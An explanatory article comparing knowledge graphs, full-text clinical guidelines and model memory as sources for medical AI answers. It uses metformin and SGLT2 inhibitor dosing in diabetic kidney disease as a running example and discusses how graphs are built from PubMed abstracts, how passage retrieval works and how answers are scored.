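# Knowledge graphs, full-text guidelines and model memory as sources for medical AI answers

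## What sources can a medical language model answer from?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes replies to questions in ordinary language. Patients and clinicians ask such models medical questions. A model can answer from its training, because its numerical parameters retain a good deal of medicine, which researchers call parametric knowledge or model memory. Developers can also connect the model to an outside source, so that the system retrieves material for each question before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The source may be a collection of passages from longer documents, such as clinical guidelines, or a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities with named relations between them, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026),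 in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, counted 157 studies of RAG systems in health care, 27 of which used a graph.

### One patient, three sources

Which glucose-lowering drug, and at what dose, suits an adult with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38? The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is a laboratory estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. A value that stays below 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease. Metformin is the long-standing first choice, but the kidneys clear it, so an ordinary dose can build up in this patient and, rarely, cause a dangerous excess of lactic acid. SGLT2 inhibitors such as dapagliflozin make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine and have also slowed kidney disease in trials.

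Without documents, which is the closed-book condition, a current model would probably suggest a reduced dose of metformin and an SGLT2 inhibitor. That answer is reasonable, but it comes with no date or source, and the thresholds behind it have changed. The 2020 guideline from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, which writes international kidney guidelines) recommended both drugs as first-line treatment down to an eGFR of 30, according to the summary *Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetes* (2021). The 2022 edition lowered the threshold for SGLT2 inhibitors to 20. Training text is likely to contain both numbers. The difference doesn't matter for a patient with an eGFR of 38, but it may determine whether the model suggests an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient at 25. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues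 (2026) wrote 630 test scenarios based on recently revised guidance and found that Google's Gemini models often used the superseded version when working without retrieval.

A knowledge graph would offer triples of subject, relation and object, such as (metformin, Treat, type 2 diabetes) and (dapagliflozin, Treat, chronic kidney disease). *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract nearly three million triples from the abstracts of ten million papers on PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. Its entities belong to six categories (gene, disease, chemical, genetic variant, species and cell line), connected by twelve relations that include Treat, Prevent, Cause and Drug Interact. Each triple carries a confidence score, a date and the PubMed numbers of the abstracts behind it. This record, called provenance, lets a reader trace the fact to its origin,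 which a closed-book answer does not allow. But an eGFR band fits none of the six categories and a daily dose has no field of its own, so nothing in the graph can be matched to the patient's eGFR of 38. Researchers call this a coverage gap, meaning that the source lacks information the question needs.

A guideline passage can give specific eGFR thresholds and doses. The joint report of the American Diabetes Association (ADA) and KDIGO, *Diabetes Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (de Boer, Khunti and colleagues, 2022), recommends metformin at an eGFR of 30 or above, reduced to 1,000 mg daily between 30 and 44, and an SGLT2 inhibitor at 20 or above. This provides both the drug and the dose for the patient with an eGFR of 38. The British *Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association Joint Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Karalliedde, McCafferty and colleagues, 2025)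 recommend the same daily amount of metformin, taken as two 500 mg doses, and say that clinicians should check kidney function every three months and pause the drug during dehydration or severe infection.

Even full text does not always give one answer. According to *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration advises against starting metformin below an eGFR of 45. The British guideline allows a cautious start between 30 and 45. The right reply for this patient therefore depends on the country and on whether the patient already takes the drug, and the question gives neither. The British guideline is also firmer in its running text, which instructs clinicians to omit metformin below 30, than in its dosing table, which makes no firm recommendation there and notes that some specialists still use 500 to 1,000 mg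 a day. A search that returns only one of these passages is a retrieval miss, because the document contains the other.

### Findings and recommendations

Some medical documents report what happened in a study, while others tell clinicians what to do. An abstract, the summary at the start of a research paper, normally reports a finding. In the DAPA-CKD trial, for example, people with chronic kidney disease took 10 mg of dapagliflozin or a placebo. *Expert Consensus Statement on Simplified Glycemic Care* cites the trial's hazard ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.68) for a sustained halving of eGFR, kidney failure or death from kidney causes, which means these events occurred at a 44% lower rate with the drug. The full paper also reports a finding, but adds details such as exclusion criteria, side effects and results by subgroup.

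A systematic review gathers the trials on one question and often pools their results. The review of SGLT2 inhibitors that the same consensus statement cites covered 13 trials and 90,413 people, and found a 37% lower risk of kidney disease progression. That finding is stronger than any single trial can give, but it leaves open who should take the drug.

In a clinical guideline, a panel weighs the reviews and issues recommendations, usually with a grade. *The 2026 Guideline on the Management of CKD in diabetes* (2026), a set of slides by de Boer, co-chair of KDIGO's diabetes guideline, shows the pooled result of 37% beside the recommendation to treat adults with type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of at least 20 with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The recommendation is graded 1A, where 1 means strong and A means high-certainty evidence. Choosing 20 as the cut-off took judgement, because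 three main trials enrolled patients only down to an eGFR of 30, 25 and 20 respectively, and direct evidence is limited below 25, according to the review *Four Pillars in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease G4-G5* (2026).

Point-of-care references, such as BMJ Best Practice and UpToDate, also state recommendations. Editors arrange them by condition for clinicians to consult during a visit and revise entries continuously, whereas guideline bodies tend to issue a new edition every few years. The latest final edition of KDIGO's diabetes guideline, for example, dates from 2022. KDIGO released a draft update in 2026, based on studies published through July 2025, but late that year it still described the new edition as forthcoming. The 2022 edition recommends GLP-1 drugs (mostly injections, such as semaglutide) for people who miss their glucose target on metformin or an SGLT2 inhibitor,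 or cannot take those drugs. The draft that de Boer presented widens this to anyone with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease who is at high risk of heart or kidney events, which could mean a third drug for the patient at 38.

A knowledge graph that draws on trial abstracts will mostly contain findings rather than recommendations. A model that reads "dapagliflozin, Treat, chronic kidney disease" has to work out the recommendation itself, using whatever its memory contains about thresholds and doses.

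### Source text and stored form

The comparison "graphs versus guidelines" combines two choices. One is the source text, which can be an abstract or a full document. The other is how a system stores that text, as a graph or as passages.

The kidney documents show that using only abstracts and reducing text to triples can each lose information. The abstract of the ADA and KDIGO report mentions guidance on metformin, but the dose and eGFR threshold appear only in the body. A system with access to the abstract alone will lack them, whether it stores text or triples. The abstract of the DAPA-CKD trial includes the 10 mg dose and the participants' eGFR range. A text search over abstracts could return both, but a bare Treat triple from the same abstract omits them.

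A graph can also be built from full text. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes a medical assistant that can retrieve from a graph built from clinical guidelines or from the guidelines' original text units. Hybrid retrieval gives the model both graph facts and passages. Combining the two variables gives four conditions, and closed-book answering is the baseline for all of them.

| | Stored as a graph | Stored as passages |
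|---|---|---|
| **Abstracts** | Triples from PubMed abstracts, as in the graph of Zhang and colleagues | Search over PubMed abstracts that returns their text |
| **Full text** | Graph of guideline content, as in *MED-COPILOT* (which adds text units) | Guideline passages, or the point-of-care monographs and excerpts that Bergamaschi and colleagues gave to their models |

Some graphs are not in the table because their makers assembled them from existing biomedical databases. Of these, PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms, appears most often in medical question answering.

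Many published comparisons change both the source text and its format. If passages from full guidelines outperform a graph built from abstracts, the reason may be that the guidelines contain the dose, or that prose keeps the conditions that triples drop. The design cannot separate these explanations, so it cannot show that "RAG beats knowledge graphs". A clean test changes only one variable, for instance by building the graph from the same guideline that supplies the passages. Zhang and colleagues compared their graph with an older one, SemMedDB, and with no retrieval. Both graphs draw on PubMed abstracts, so the experiment provides evidence about graph quality but not about how graphs compare with passages.

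Every comparison should include a closed-book baseline, where the model answers without documents, because a model can still draw on its training even when it has documents. A model given a passage about metformin can state a dose it learned in training (parametric-knowledge leakage), so a correct answer alone does not show that the answer came from the retrieved text.

### How researchers score the answers

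The oldest measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The usual test, MedQA, has questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. It is cheap to run and needs no human grader, but current scores leave little room for improvement. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, measured 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 500 MedQA questions without any retrieval, so even a perfect source could add only ten percentage points. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, reran eight candidate benchmarks and excluded three tests of medical knowledge because their scores had saturated.

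Rubric grading suits free-text answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for each one. Every criterion carries points, some of them negative, and an automated grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of points for all met criteria divided by the sum of the available positive points, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1:

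score = clip( Σ points of met criteria / Σ positive points, 0, 1 )

If an answer meets criteria worth 10 and 4 points out of a possible 20 and gets a 5-point penalty, it scores (10 + 4 − 5) / 20 = 45%.

A HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which subset it comes from. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru got 46.5 for GPT-5.2 on the full set and 90.9 on the Consensus subset, which has a few widely agreed criteria per question and no penalties. The benchmark's own ideal answers scored only about 47 on the full set with the same grader. Low percentages are normal for long rubrics. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, physicians' own answers met about 10 criteria on average. A score of 40% on such a test can therefore be higher than the doctors' score. HealthBench Professional is a harder version of HealthBench with 525 cases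 from clinicians' own queries.

Guideline adherence is the measure closest to the question about the patient at 38. Bergamaschi and colleagues turned BMJ Best Practice entries into patient scenarios and had a language model grade each management plan from 1 to 4. A 4 matches the recommendation or offers an acceptable equivalent, a 3 is suboptimal but safe, a 2 has a clinically significant omission, and a 1 contains an error such as a contraindicated drug or an unsafe dose. Adherence is the share of plans that score 4. Prescribing the full 2,000 mg of metformin a day for the patient at 38 would risk a 1, while forgetting the follow-up kidney test would more likely lower the score by one point. The automated grader gave the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 plans. When the model being tested also receives the BMJ entry as its source, the entry supplies both the evidence and the answer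 key, so the score measures agreement with BMJ Best Practice, which is not quite the same as correctness.

These measures all apply to the final answer, whereas retrieval recall and precision apply to the search. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five titles from the 354 US entries, it found the right entry for 97.3% of treatment scenarios. It chose 3.84 titles on average across all scenarios, so if only the source entry counts as relevant, pooled precision cannot exceed about 26%. High recall with low precision means that the search returned the right text along with distractors. To remove the effect of search, researchers give the model the correct document, which they call an oracle condition. Only 47 of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues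 reviewed evaluated retrieval separately. In the rest, there is no way to tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the model's reading.

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have shifted it. GPT-5.2's score of 90.9 on HealthBench Consensus came from 150 questions, with a 95% interval of 87.4 to 94.4. If researchers drew many fresh samples of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Two systems that score three points apart on a test of this size may well be equally good. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's eight-question pilot, where each answer was worth 12.5 points, adding a knowledge graph appeared to change results by anything from a 25-point gain to a 12.5-point loss, depending on the strength of the model. The pattern disappeared when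 they ran 200 questions.

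## How is a knowledge graph built from abstracts, and what gets lost?

Doses and eGFR thresholds can be lost when authors condense a paper into an abstract or when software condenses the abstract into a triple. MedKGent is a good graph for tracing losses at both stages because Zhang and colleagues documented each step of its construction.

They collected more than 20 million abstracts from PubMed, and over 16 million remained after they dropped failed downloads and records without an abstract. They then kept only those published from 1975 to 2023 that were 100 to 300 words long, because very short and very long abstracts often contained irregular or uninformative text. They processed the remaining 10,014,314 in order of publication, one day at a time, so that information from newer papers could update what was already in the graph.

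### From abstract to edge

The pipeline begins with entity recognition, which finds the things an abstract mentions. PubTator3, a tool from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, marks entities in the graph's six categories and attaches a standard identifier to each. Diseases and chemicals get a code from MeSH, the controlled vocabulary that librarians use to index PubMed. Synonyms get the same identifier, so "ANP", "atrial NP" and "NPPA" all become gene 4878. Each node also stores its aliases and an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings.

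Mistakes at this stage carry through to the finished graph. In their paper on *SKiM-GPT*, a system that tests hypotheses against PubMed abstracts, Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) give the example of "AHR", which can mean the aryl hydrocarbon receptor gene or an adjusted hazard ratio. If the recogniser picks the wrong meaning, a trial statistic can enter the graph as a gene. Anything outside the six categories, such as dialysis or surgery, doesn't become a node.

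To extract relations, a language model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) receives the abstract with its list of entities and assigns one of twelve relations to each pair that seems related. One of these relations, Associate, covers complex or unclear relationships. Zhang and colleagues write that the model uses its internal knowledge here, and they list plausible but unsupported relations as a risk. A triple with a PubMed number attached may therefore come partly from the model's training.

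The team ran each extraction prompt 50 times with some randomness and counted how often each triple appeared. A triple that appeared in 45 of the 50 runs got a confidence score of 0.90. They rounded scores down to the nearest 0.05 and discarded triples below 0.6. The score measures how consistently one model draws a relation from one abstract, but does not take into account whether the abstract describes a randomised trial, a case report or an experiment in mice.

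When a later abstract yields a triple that the graph already has, the two merge and the confidence rises:

s_new = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′)

Here s is the existing score and s′ is the score of the new extraction. An edge at 0.70 that meets a new extraction at 0.90 moves to 1 − (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.97. Three abstracts that barely qualify, at 0.6 each, give 0.936. The formula treats every abstract as independent evidence, but medical papers often aren't independent. Ten reviews of the same small trial would push its edge's score close to 1. The formula also cannot lower a score, so a later trial that finds no benefit leaves it unchanged.

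The edge takes the date of the most recent paper that supports it. A 2022 review that mentions an abandoned treatment as if it still worked would therefore give that treatment a 2022 timestamp. The edge also keeps the PubMed numbers of all supporting papers, so a reader can recover the earlier dates and open each abstract. But it doesn't record which sentence in a paper supports it, so the reader has to find that sentence.

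MedKGent allows only one relation per pair of entities, so a conflict arises when a new abstract suggests a different relation for a pair the graph has already linked. The language model receives both candidates with their scores and dates and picks one to keep. This works when one paper reports a vague association and another specifies it, but it loses information when both relations are true. For example, some antiarrhythmic drugs treat arrhythmias but can also provoke them, and the graph can record only one of these facts unless the abstracts name different arrhythmias.

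### Size and accuracy

About a third of the abstracts (3,472,524) yielded triples. Merging and conflict handling reduced the 8,922,152 triples to 2,971,384 edges between 156,275 nodes. Most nodes are genes and chemicals. The graph is awkward for clinical questions because much of it describes molecular biology and its most common relation, Associate, doesn't specify how two nodes are related. Prevent and Drug Interact are among the rarest relations.

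To check accuracy, Zhang and colleagues had two language models grade 83,438 triples against the abstracts they came from. GPT-4.1 accepted 85.44% and DeepSeek-v3 accepted 88.10%. Two annotators with PhDs separately graded 2,767 triples from 1,000 abstracts, and each accepted more than 86%. The standard was lenient because a triple passed if the connection was right in direction, even when the relation label was imprecise. At the annotators' rate, up to one triple in seven still failed.

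These figures measure the precision of extraction. The study did not measure recall, so it doesn't show how many relations in the abstracts the pipeline missed. It also graded triples before merging, so it gives no error rate for the choices between conflicting relations. A triple counted as valid if it matched its abstract, even if it left out the dose.

In *VectorGraphRAG*, Giarelis, Mastrokostas and Karacapidilis had GPT-4o mini turn about 120,000 medical exam questions and their answers into one triple each, for $2.49 in total. They saved the triples in a spreadsheet format that medical experts can correct. Each of these triples traces back to an exam question, whereas a MedKGent triple traces back to a study.

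### How a question reaches the graph

Retrieval starts by linking the question to nodes. MedKGent's method extracts the question's medical entities, such as "type 2 diabetes" and "metformin", and looks for a node with the same identifier. If there is none, it tries the list of aliases, then takes the node with the nearest embedding. This last step always returns a node, even if the graph contains only a loosely related concept. Giarelis and colleagues split the question into phrases of one to three words and guard against poor matches by accepting an entity only if its similarity to a phrase exceeds 0.9.

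MedKGent then collects every triple that includes a linked node. An average node has about 40 edges (2.97 million edges with two ends each, divided by 156,275 nodes), and a common disease has far more. A language model ranks the triples by relevance and passes the top five to the model that answers. Giarelis and colleagues passed on as many as 300 triples in their best configuration.

Some connections only appear when findings from different papers are combined. Freeman and colleagues recall the classic case of fish oil and Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels constrict in the cold. Some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's, which suggested a treatment before the connection was widely known. A two-step search can find such chains, but at 40 edges per node it returns around 1,600 paths, most of them irrelevant. Even when both edges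 are true, the chain is only a hypothesis, because the two studies may have involved different patients and the triples would not show it.

The alternative to expansion is to have a model write a database query. Many graph databases accept queries in a language called Cypher. An illustrative query for drugs that treat chronic kidney disease might look like this:

```
MATCH (drug:Chemical)-[r:Treat]->(d:Disease {name: "chronic kidney disease"})
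RETURN drug.name, r.confidence, r.pubmed_ids
ORDER BY r.confidence DESC LIMIT 5
```

A query is more exact than a neighbourhood search and can count, sort and filter. But the model may write a valid Cypher query that doesn't match the question, for instance because it reverses the direction of a relationship. *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* describes a system for liver disease that checks the logic of each query before running it. The system then assesses whether the results are sufficient, partly by asking a model repeatedly and cross-checking with a second model, and changes the search if they aren't.

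A different search can find facts that the first one missed, but only if the graph contains them. If the query above also required a minimum eGFR of 38 or lower, the database would return an empty list, because MedKGent's edges have no field for minimum eGFR. A system that concluded from this that no treatment exists would be badly wrong. Sorting by confidence is also risky, because it favours drugs with a long publication record over newer ones that may work better.

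### One trial sentence as a triple

The following sentence is invented for illustration, as is the drug:

"In 2,400 adults with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 60, drug A 10 mg once daily lowered the risk of kidney failure compared with placebo (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% CI 0.56 to 0.88) but did not lower the risk of stroke."

A pipeline like MedKGent's would probably produce the triple (drug A, Treat, kidney failure). The table compares it with the sentence and lists fields a builder could add to the edge.

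| Content of the sentence | In the triple? | Field that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Yes | None needed |
| 10 mg once daily | No | Dose and frequency |
| Adults with type 2 diabetes, eGFR 30 to 60 | No | Condition, minimum eGFR, maximum eGFR |
| Placebo | No | Comparator |
| Lower risk of kidney failure | Only as "Treat" | Outcome and direction of effect |
| Hazard ratio 0.70 (0.56 to 0.88) | No | Effect measure, value and interval |
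| No lower risk of stroke | No | A second edge with the result "no difference found" |

The triple also distorts the part it keeps. The drug made kidney failure less likely in people who did not yet have it, but "Treat" suggests that it helps people who already do. The trial did not enrol people with kidney failure, defined as an eGFR below 15. "Prevent" would be the better relation, but Zhang and colleagues define it as one that typically connects diseases and genetic variants.

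With the extra fields, a user could search for drugs whose trials included patients with an eGFR of 38, and the answer would come with a dose. But two trials of the same drug at different doses can no longer merge into one edge, so the builder needs a separate edge for each trial, or a node for each trial result that connects to the drug, population, comparator and outcome. Extraction also gets harder. If a model fills each of five fields correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, all five will be right in only 59% of cases, and a wrong dose may do more harm than a missing one.

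Some builders have begun to add such fields. *ChronoMedKG*, by Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues, describes a graph that records when findings appear in the course of a disease, since a symptom that points to one disease at age 3 may point to a different one at 13. They report that three widely used graphs, PrimeKG, Hetionet and iKraph, do not encode when a finding becomes clinically relevant.

Negative results are harder to restore than doses. None of MedKGent's twelve relations means "does not treat". When a trial finds that a drug has no effect on stroke, the pipeline can drop the result or record a vague Associate edge, which a model could easily interpret as a link. If the pipeline drops the result, the graph looks the same as if no one had tested the drug for stroke. Similarly, the Compare relation records that a study compared two drugs but not which one did better, which is usually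 what the person asking wants to know.

The edge stores the abstract's PubMed number, so the abstract can be retrieved along with the triple. This would recover most of the lost information, but not anything the abstract leaves out.

### What abstracts leave out

CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, lists what a trial abstract should contain. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline for surgical trial abstracts*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) scored 651 abstracts against this list, using 14 items worth 25 points in total. The average score was 9.06. The abstracts earned 65.2% of the available points for describing the intervention, 51.3% for the participants, 37.3% for harms and 21.7% for the number of patients analysed.

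The same team then had GPT-4o write new abstracts from the full papers, with strict instructions not to invent anything. The 250-word versions averaged 16.46 points and the score for harms rose to 79.6%, although the new abstracts were on average 43 words shorter than the originals. Much of the missing information was therefore in the papers, and the abstracts had room for it. GPT-4o also scored the abstracts and may have favoured its own writing. Its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human experts (a concordance of 0.71), but the team measured this on only 20 abstracts, and the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.86.

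Human assessors found similar gaps in dentistry. Bralić, Puljak and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine*, examined 400 abstracts from leading dental journals. Of these, 92.5% reported interventions adequately, but only 22 (5.5%) did so for harms, and 377 did not mention harms at all. Two abstracts described the participants fully and 298 did so in part. Reporting did not improve between 2015 and 2023. The assessors were checking for items on a list, so some abstracts may not mention harms because none occurred in the trial.

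Neither study counted missing doses or subgroup results separately. The intervention scores are the closest figures for dosing, and they differ widely between the two fields. The problem is clearer for harms, because no pipeline can extract a Cause edge for a side effect that the abstract omits. A graph built from abstracts will therefore tend to make treatments look safer than they did in the trials.

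Abstracts preserve the general subject of a study better than its details. *PICO-based assessment and categorization of evidence for digital health interventions* compared categories based on abstracts with 138 full texts. The full texts confirmed the population in 96.4% of cases and the intervention in 92.0%, but the comparator in only 79.0% and the outcomes in 75.4%. Most corrections added information missing from the abstract.

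Authors also tend to pick results that look good for the abstract. In trials of stem-cell treatment for knee osteoarthritis, *Analysis of P Values in the Abstract Compared With the Main Text* found that abstracts were more than three times as likely as main texts to report statistically significant P values. Almost one abstract in ten (9.8%) left out the trial's primary outcome, the result it was mainly designed to measure. This is one small field, but the bias matters for any graph that raises its confidence with each repeated positive finding and has no edge for a negative one.

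MedKGent may lose more information by removing abstracts longer than 300 words as noise. The surgical abstracts that Abiola and colleagues collected had a median of 258 words and varied widely in length, so a good number must have exceeded that limit. Longer abstracts in that set also tended to be more complete, so the filter probably removes some of the best-reported trials.

Another paper's abstract might supply the missing fact, and two older studies of molecular biology suggest how often that happens. *Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* (2013) found that only 7% of the events its software extracted from the body of a paper also appeared in that paper's abstract. Searching all available abstracts raised the figure to 37%. *miRTex* (2015) found relations between genes and microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, in 8,618 full papers.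 In 75% of those papers, the title and abstract contained none. Both studies covered molecular events rather than doses, and extraction software has improved a great deal since, but they measured the loss on a larger scale than the recent clinical work.

Full text also helps a search find the right paper. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested searches for papers on *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. Among queries where the cited abstract lacked the needed evidence, adding passages from full papers improved the results for 46.6% and worsened them for 8.0%.

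Full papers have gaps too. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* compared journal articles on COVID-19 drug trials with the trials' entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. Serious adverse events differed from the registry entries in 72% of publications, and the published results of 14 trials did not report deaths. A graph built from full papers would therefore miss some information about harm, though less than a graph built from abstracts.

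### Why builders settle for abstracts

Abstracts are easy to obtain in bulk. PubMed contains more than 40 million citations and abstracts, according to *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a review based on a March 2026 search of the database. Not every record has an abstract; 24.6 million did in 2023. Anyone can download the collection. The US National Library of Medicine released the 2026 edition as 1,334 files, followed by daily updates (*PubMed 2026 Baseline Released*, NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026).

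The library's free archive of full papers, PubMed Central, has 11.8 million articles, a little under a third of PubMed's total. Anyone can read them, but PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* explains that only some are open to text mining and that the terms vary by article. The page gives the size of the main reusable part, the Open Access Subset, only as "millions" of articles. Some of these allow commercial use, some allow only non-commercial use, and the rest have custom terms or no machine-readable licence. PubMed Central allows automated or systematic downloading only through four named services.

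A company that wants to sell a medical assistant would therefore have to leave out articles with non-commercial licences unless it negotiated with the publishers. Even an academic team loses a large share of articles. Abiola and colleagues could use the full text of only 651 (61%) of the 1,066 surgical trials they found. *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles* (2018) already named restricted access to full papers as the main reason text mining had relied on abstracts.

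Access to abstracts can also be restricted. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, lacks abstracts for articles in Elsevier and Springer Nature journals that are not open access. In the May 2024 version, 45.5% of all works had no English abstract, although this figure also includes tables of contents, advertisements and papers in other languages. A graph built from OpenAlex would therefore miss many papers that a graph built from PubMed could include.

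Besides licensing, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using abstracts instead of full papers, which are the varied layouts of full papers, the difficulty of reading tables and figures, and the amount of computing required. MedKGent needed 50 model runs for each abstract, or about 500 million in total, on 48 graphics processors. A full paper is often 20 times as long as its abstract, and dosing schedules and subgroup results tend to be in the tables, which are the hardest part to parse. The team plans to add full papers from PubMed Central later.

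Access to full papers is slowly improving. Since July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has required papers from the work it funds to be free in PubMed Central as soon as they are published. Reuse terms will still differ between articles. A graph built from the open papers would contain more detail about each trial, but it would over-represent research whose funders insist on open access, and it could miss some of the trials behind a guideline's dosing advice.

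## How does full-text retrieval find guideline passages, and why does it miss them?

Full guidelines contain the doses and thresholds that abstracts and triples often omit, but a system still has to find the few sentences that answer a question. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a search system for 300 guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which average 9,611 words each. Like most such systems, it cuts the guidelines into passages in advance, searches them when a question arrives and gives the best matches to a language model.

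### Cutting a guideline into passages

Lewis and colleagues cut each guideline at its main headings. They split pieces longer than 600 tokens (words or parts of words) at a subsection or paragraph break, with a 50-token overlap, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour. This gave 10,195 passages.

Where a guideline is cut into passages matters because the model receives only the passages retrieved. A cut between the heading "Metformin" and the table row "eGFR 30 to 44: 1,000 mg daily" leaves the row without the drug's name, so a search for metformin may miss it. Longer passages keep the heading and row together but bring in more irrelevant text. One compromise in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) is to search short passages and then give the model the longer passage around each match.

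*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, Mayo Clinic, 2025) compared four systems that differed only in how they split the same reference text on nose surgery. Splitting it roughly every 1,000 characters gave a retrieval precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.40. Splitting it where the topic changed, and adding a short generated heading to each passage, raised these to 0.50 and 0.88, and doctors' accuracy ratings for the answers rose from 50% to 87%. The test had only 30 questions and used an old model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. The headings may explain part of the gain, since the other systems had none.

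Guidelines put many of their recommendations in tables, so the builder of a retrieval system has to decide whether to keep each table whole or split it into single recommendations. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tried both on four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a smaller model checked each claim against the five closest passages. Manual review confirmed 59 distinct errors among the claims that the checker flagged. Over three runs, the checker caught 42 of them with either format. It caught 47 when the search over single recommendations covered only the relevant guideline and section. The team could filter this way because they had written each question from a known section. A clinician's question may make the guideline obvious but will rarely name the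 section.

### Searching, reranking and choosing the top k

Passage search relies on embeddings, as MedKGent does when it matches a question's terms to nodes, but here each embedding represents a whole passage or question (2,048 numbers in the best model that Lewis and colleagues tried). If every list has length one, the similarity of question q and passage p is the sum of the products of their entries:

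similarity(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The search ranks all passages by this number. Another reason to cut documents up is that embedding models read only a limited length of text. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested two ways of handling this limit on clinical case reports. Searching only the first 512 tokens of each document put the right document in the top ten for 66.0% of queries, while searching the whole document in 512-token pieces did so for 87.5%.

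Many systems add a keyword search such as BM25, which favours passages that contain the question's rarer words and so works well for drug names. To merge the two rankings, Lewis and colleagues gave each passage a score based on its rank in each list:

score(p) = Σ w / (c + rank of p in that list)

Here w is the weight of the list and c is a constant, often 60. With equal weights of 1, a passage that ranks first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A passage that ranks third in both lists scores 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher in the combined list.

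The last step is reranking. The first search compares the question and passage as two separate lists of numbers, whereas a reranker processes the two texts together and estimates whether the passage answers the question. This is slower, so systems apply it only to the top candidates from the first search. The top k passages then go into the prompt; Lewis and colleagues used k = 10.

Embeddings alone ranked the right passage first for 71.8% of the 7,901 test questions, compared with 48.2% for BM25. Merging the two gave 69.9%, slightly worse than embeddings alone, and reranking the merged list raised this to 81.0%. The right passage was in the top ten for 99.1% of questions. These results are very good, but the questions were easy to match because a language model had written each one from the passage the search had to find. Question and passage therefore shared a topic and probably much of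 their vocabulary. Only one passage counted as correct for each question.

### A worked example of recall and precision

Answering a question from practice often requires several passages. For the patient with an eGFR of 38, suppose four passages matter: the metformin dose, the rule on starting metformin at that eGFR, the advice to pause it during dehydration, and the threshold for SGLT2 inhibitors. A search that returns five passages, two of them relevant, has a recall at 5 of 2/4 = 50% and a precision at 5 of 2/5 = 40%. If ten passages include three of the four, recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 30%. Retrieving more passages usually raises recall and lowers precision.

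Finding every required passage is much harder than finding one of them. If a search has an 80% chance of returning each of four required passages, and the chances are independent, it returns at least one 99.8% of the time and all four only 41% of the time. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested questions that draw on two to four facts from news articles and found that similarity search returned at least one relevant passage far more reliably than all the required ones. They also point out that splitting up a document separates a passage from its title, date and section, which a question may depend on. A guideline's date, for example, can show which of two thresholds is current.

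### What experts found in the retrieved passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had medical experts check each stage of the process by hand. The revised version of December 2026 reports 80,482 annotations by 18 experts, nine of them medical students and nine residents or clinical fellows. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing examination, both with and without retrieval, which gave 800 responses.

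For each question, the team listed the facts an adequate answer needs, 1,924 in total. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these facts, even partially. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts. Coverage was higher for patient questions (53.6%) than for examination questions (27.8%).

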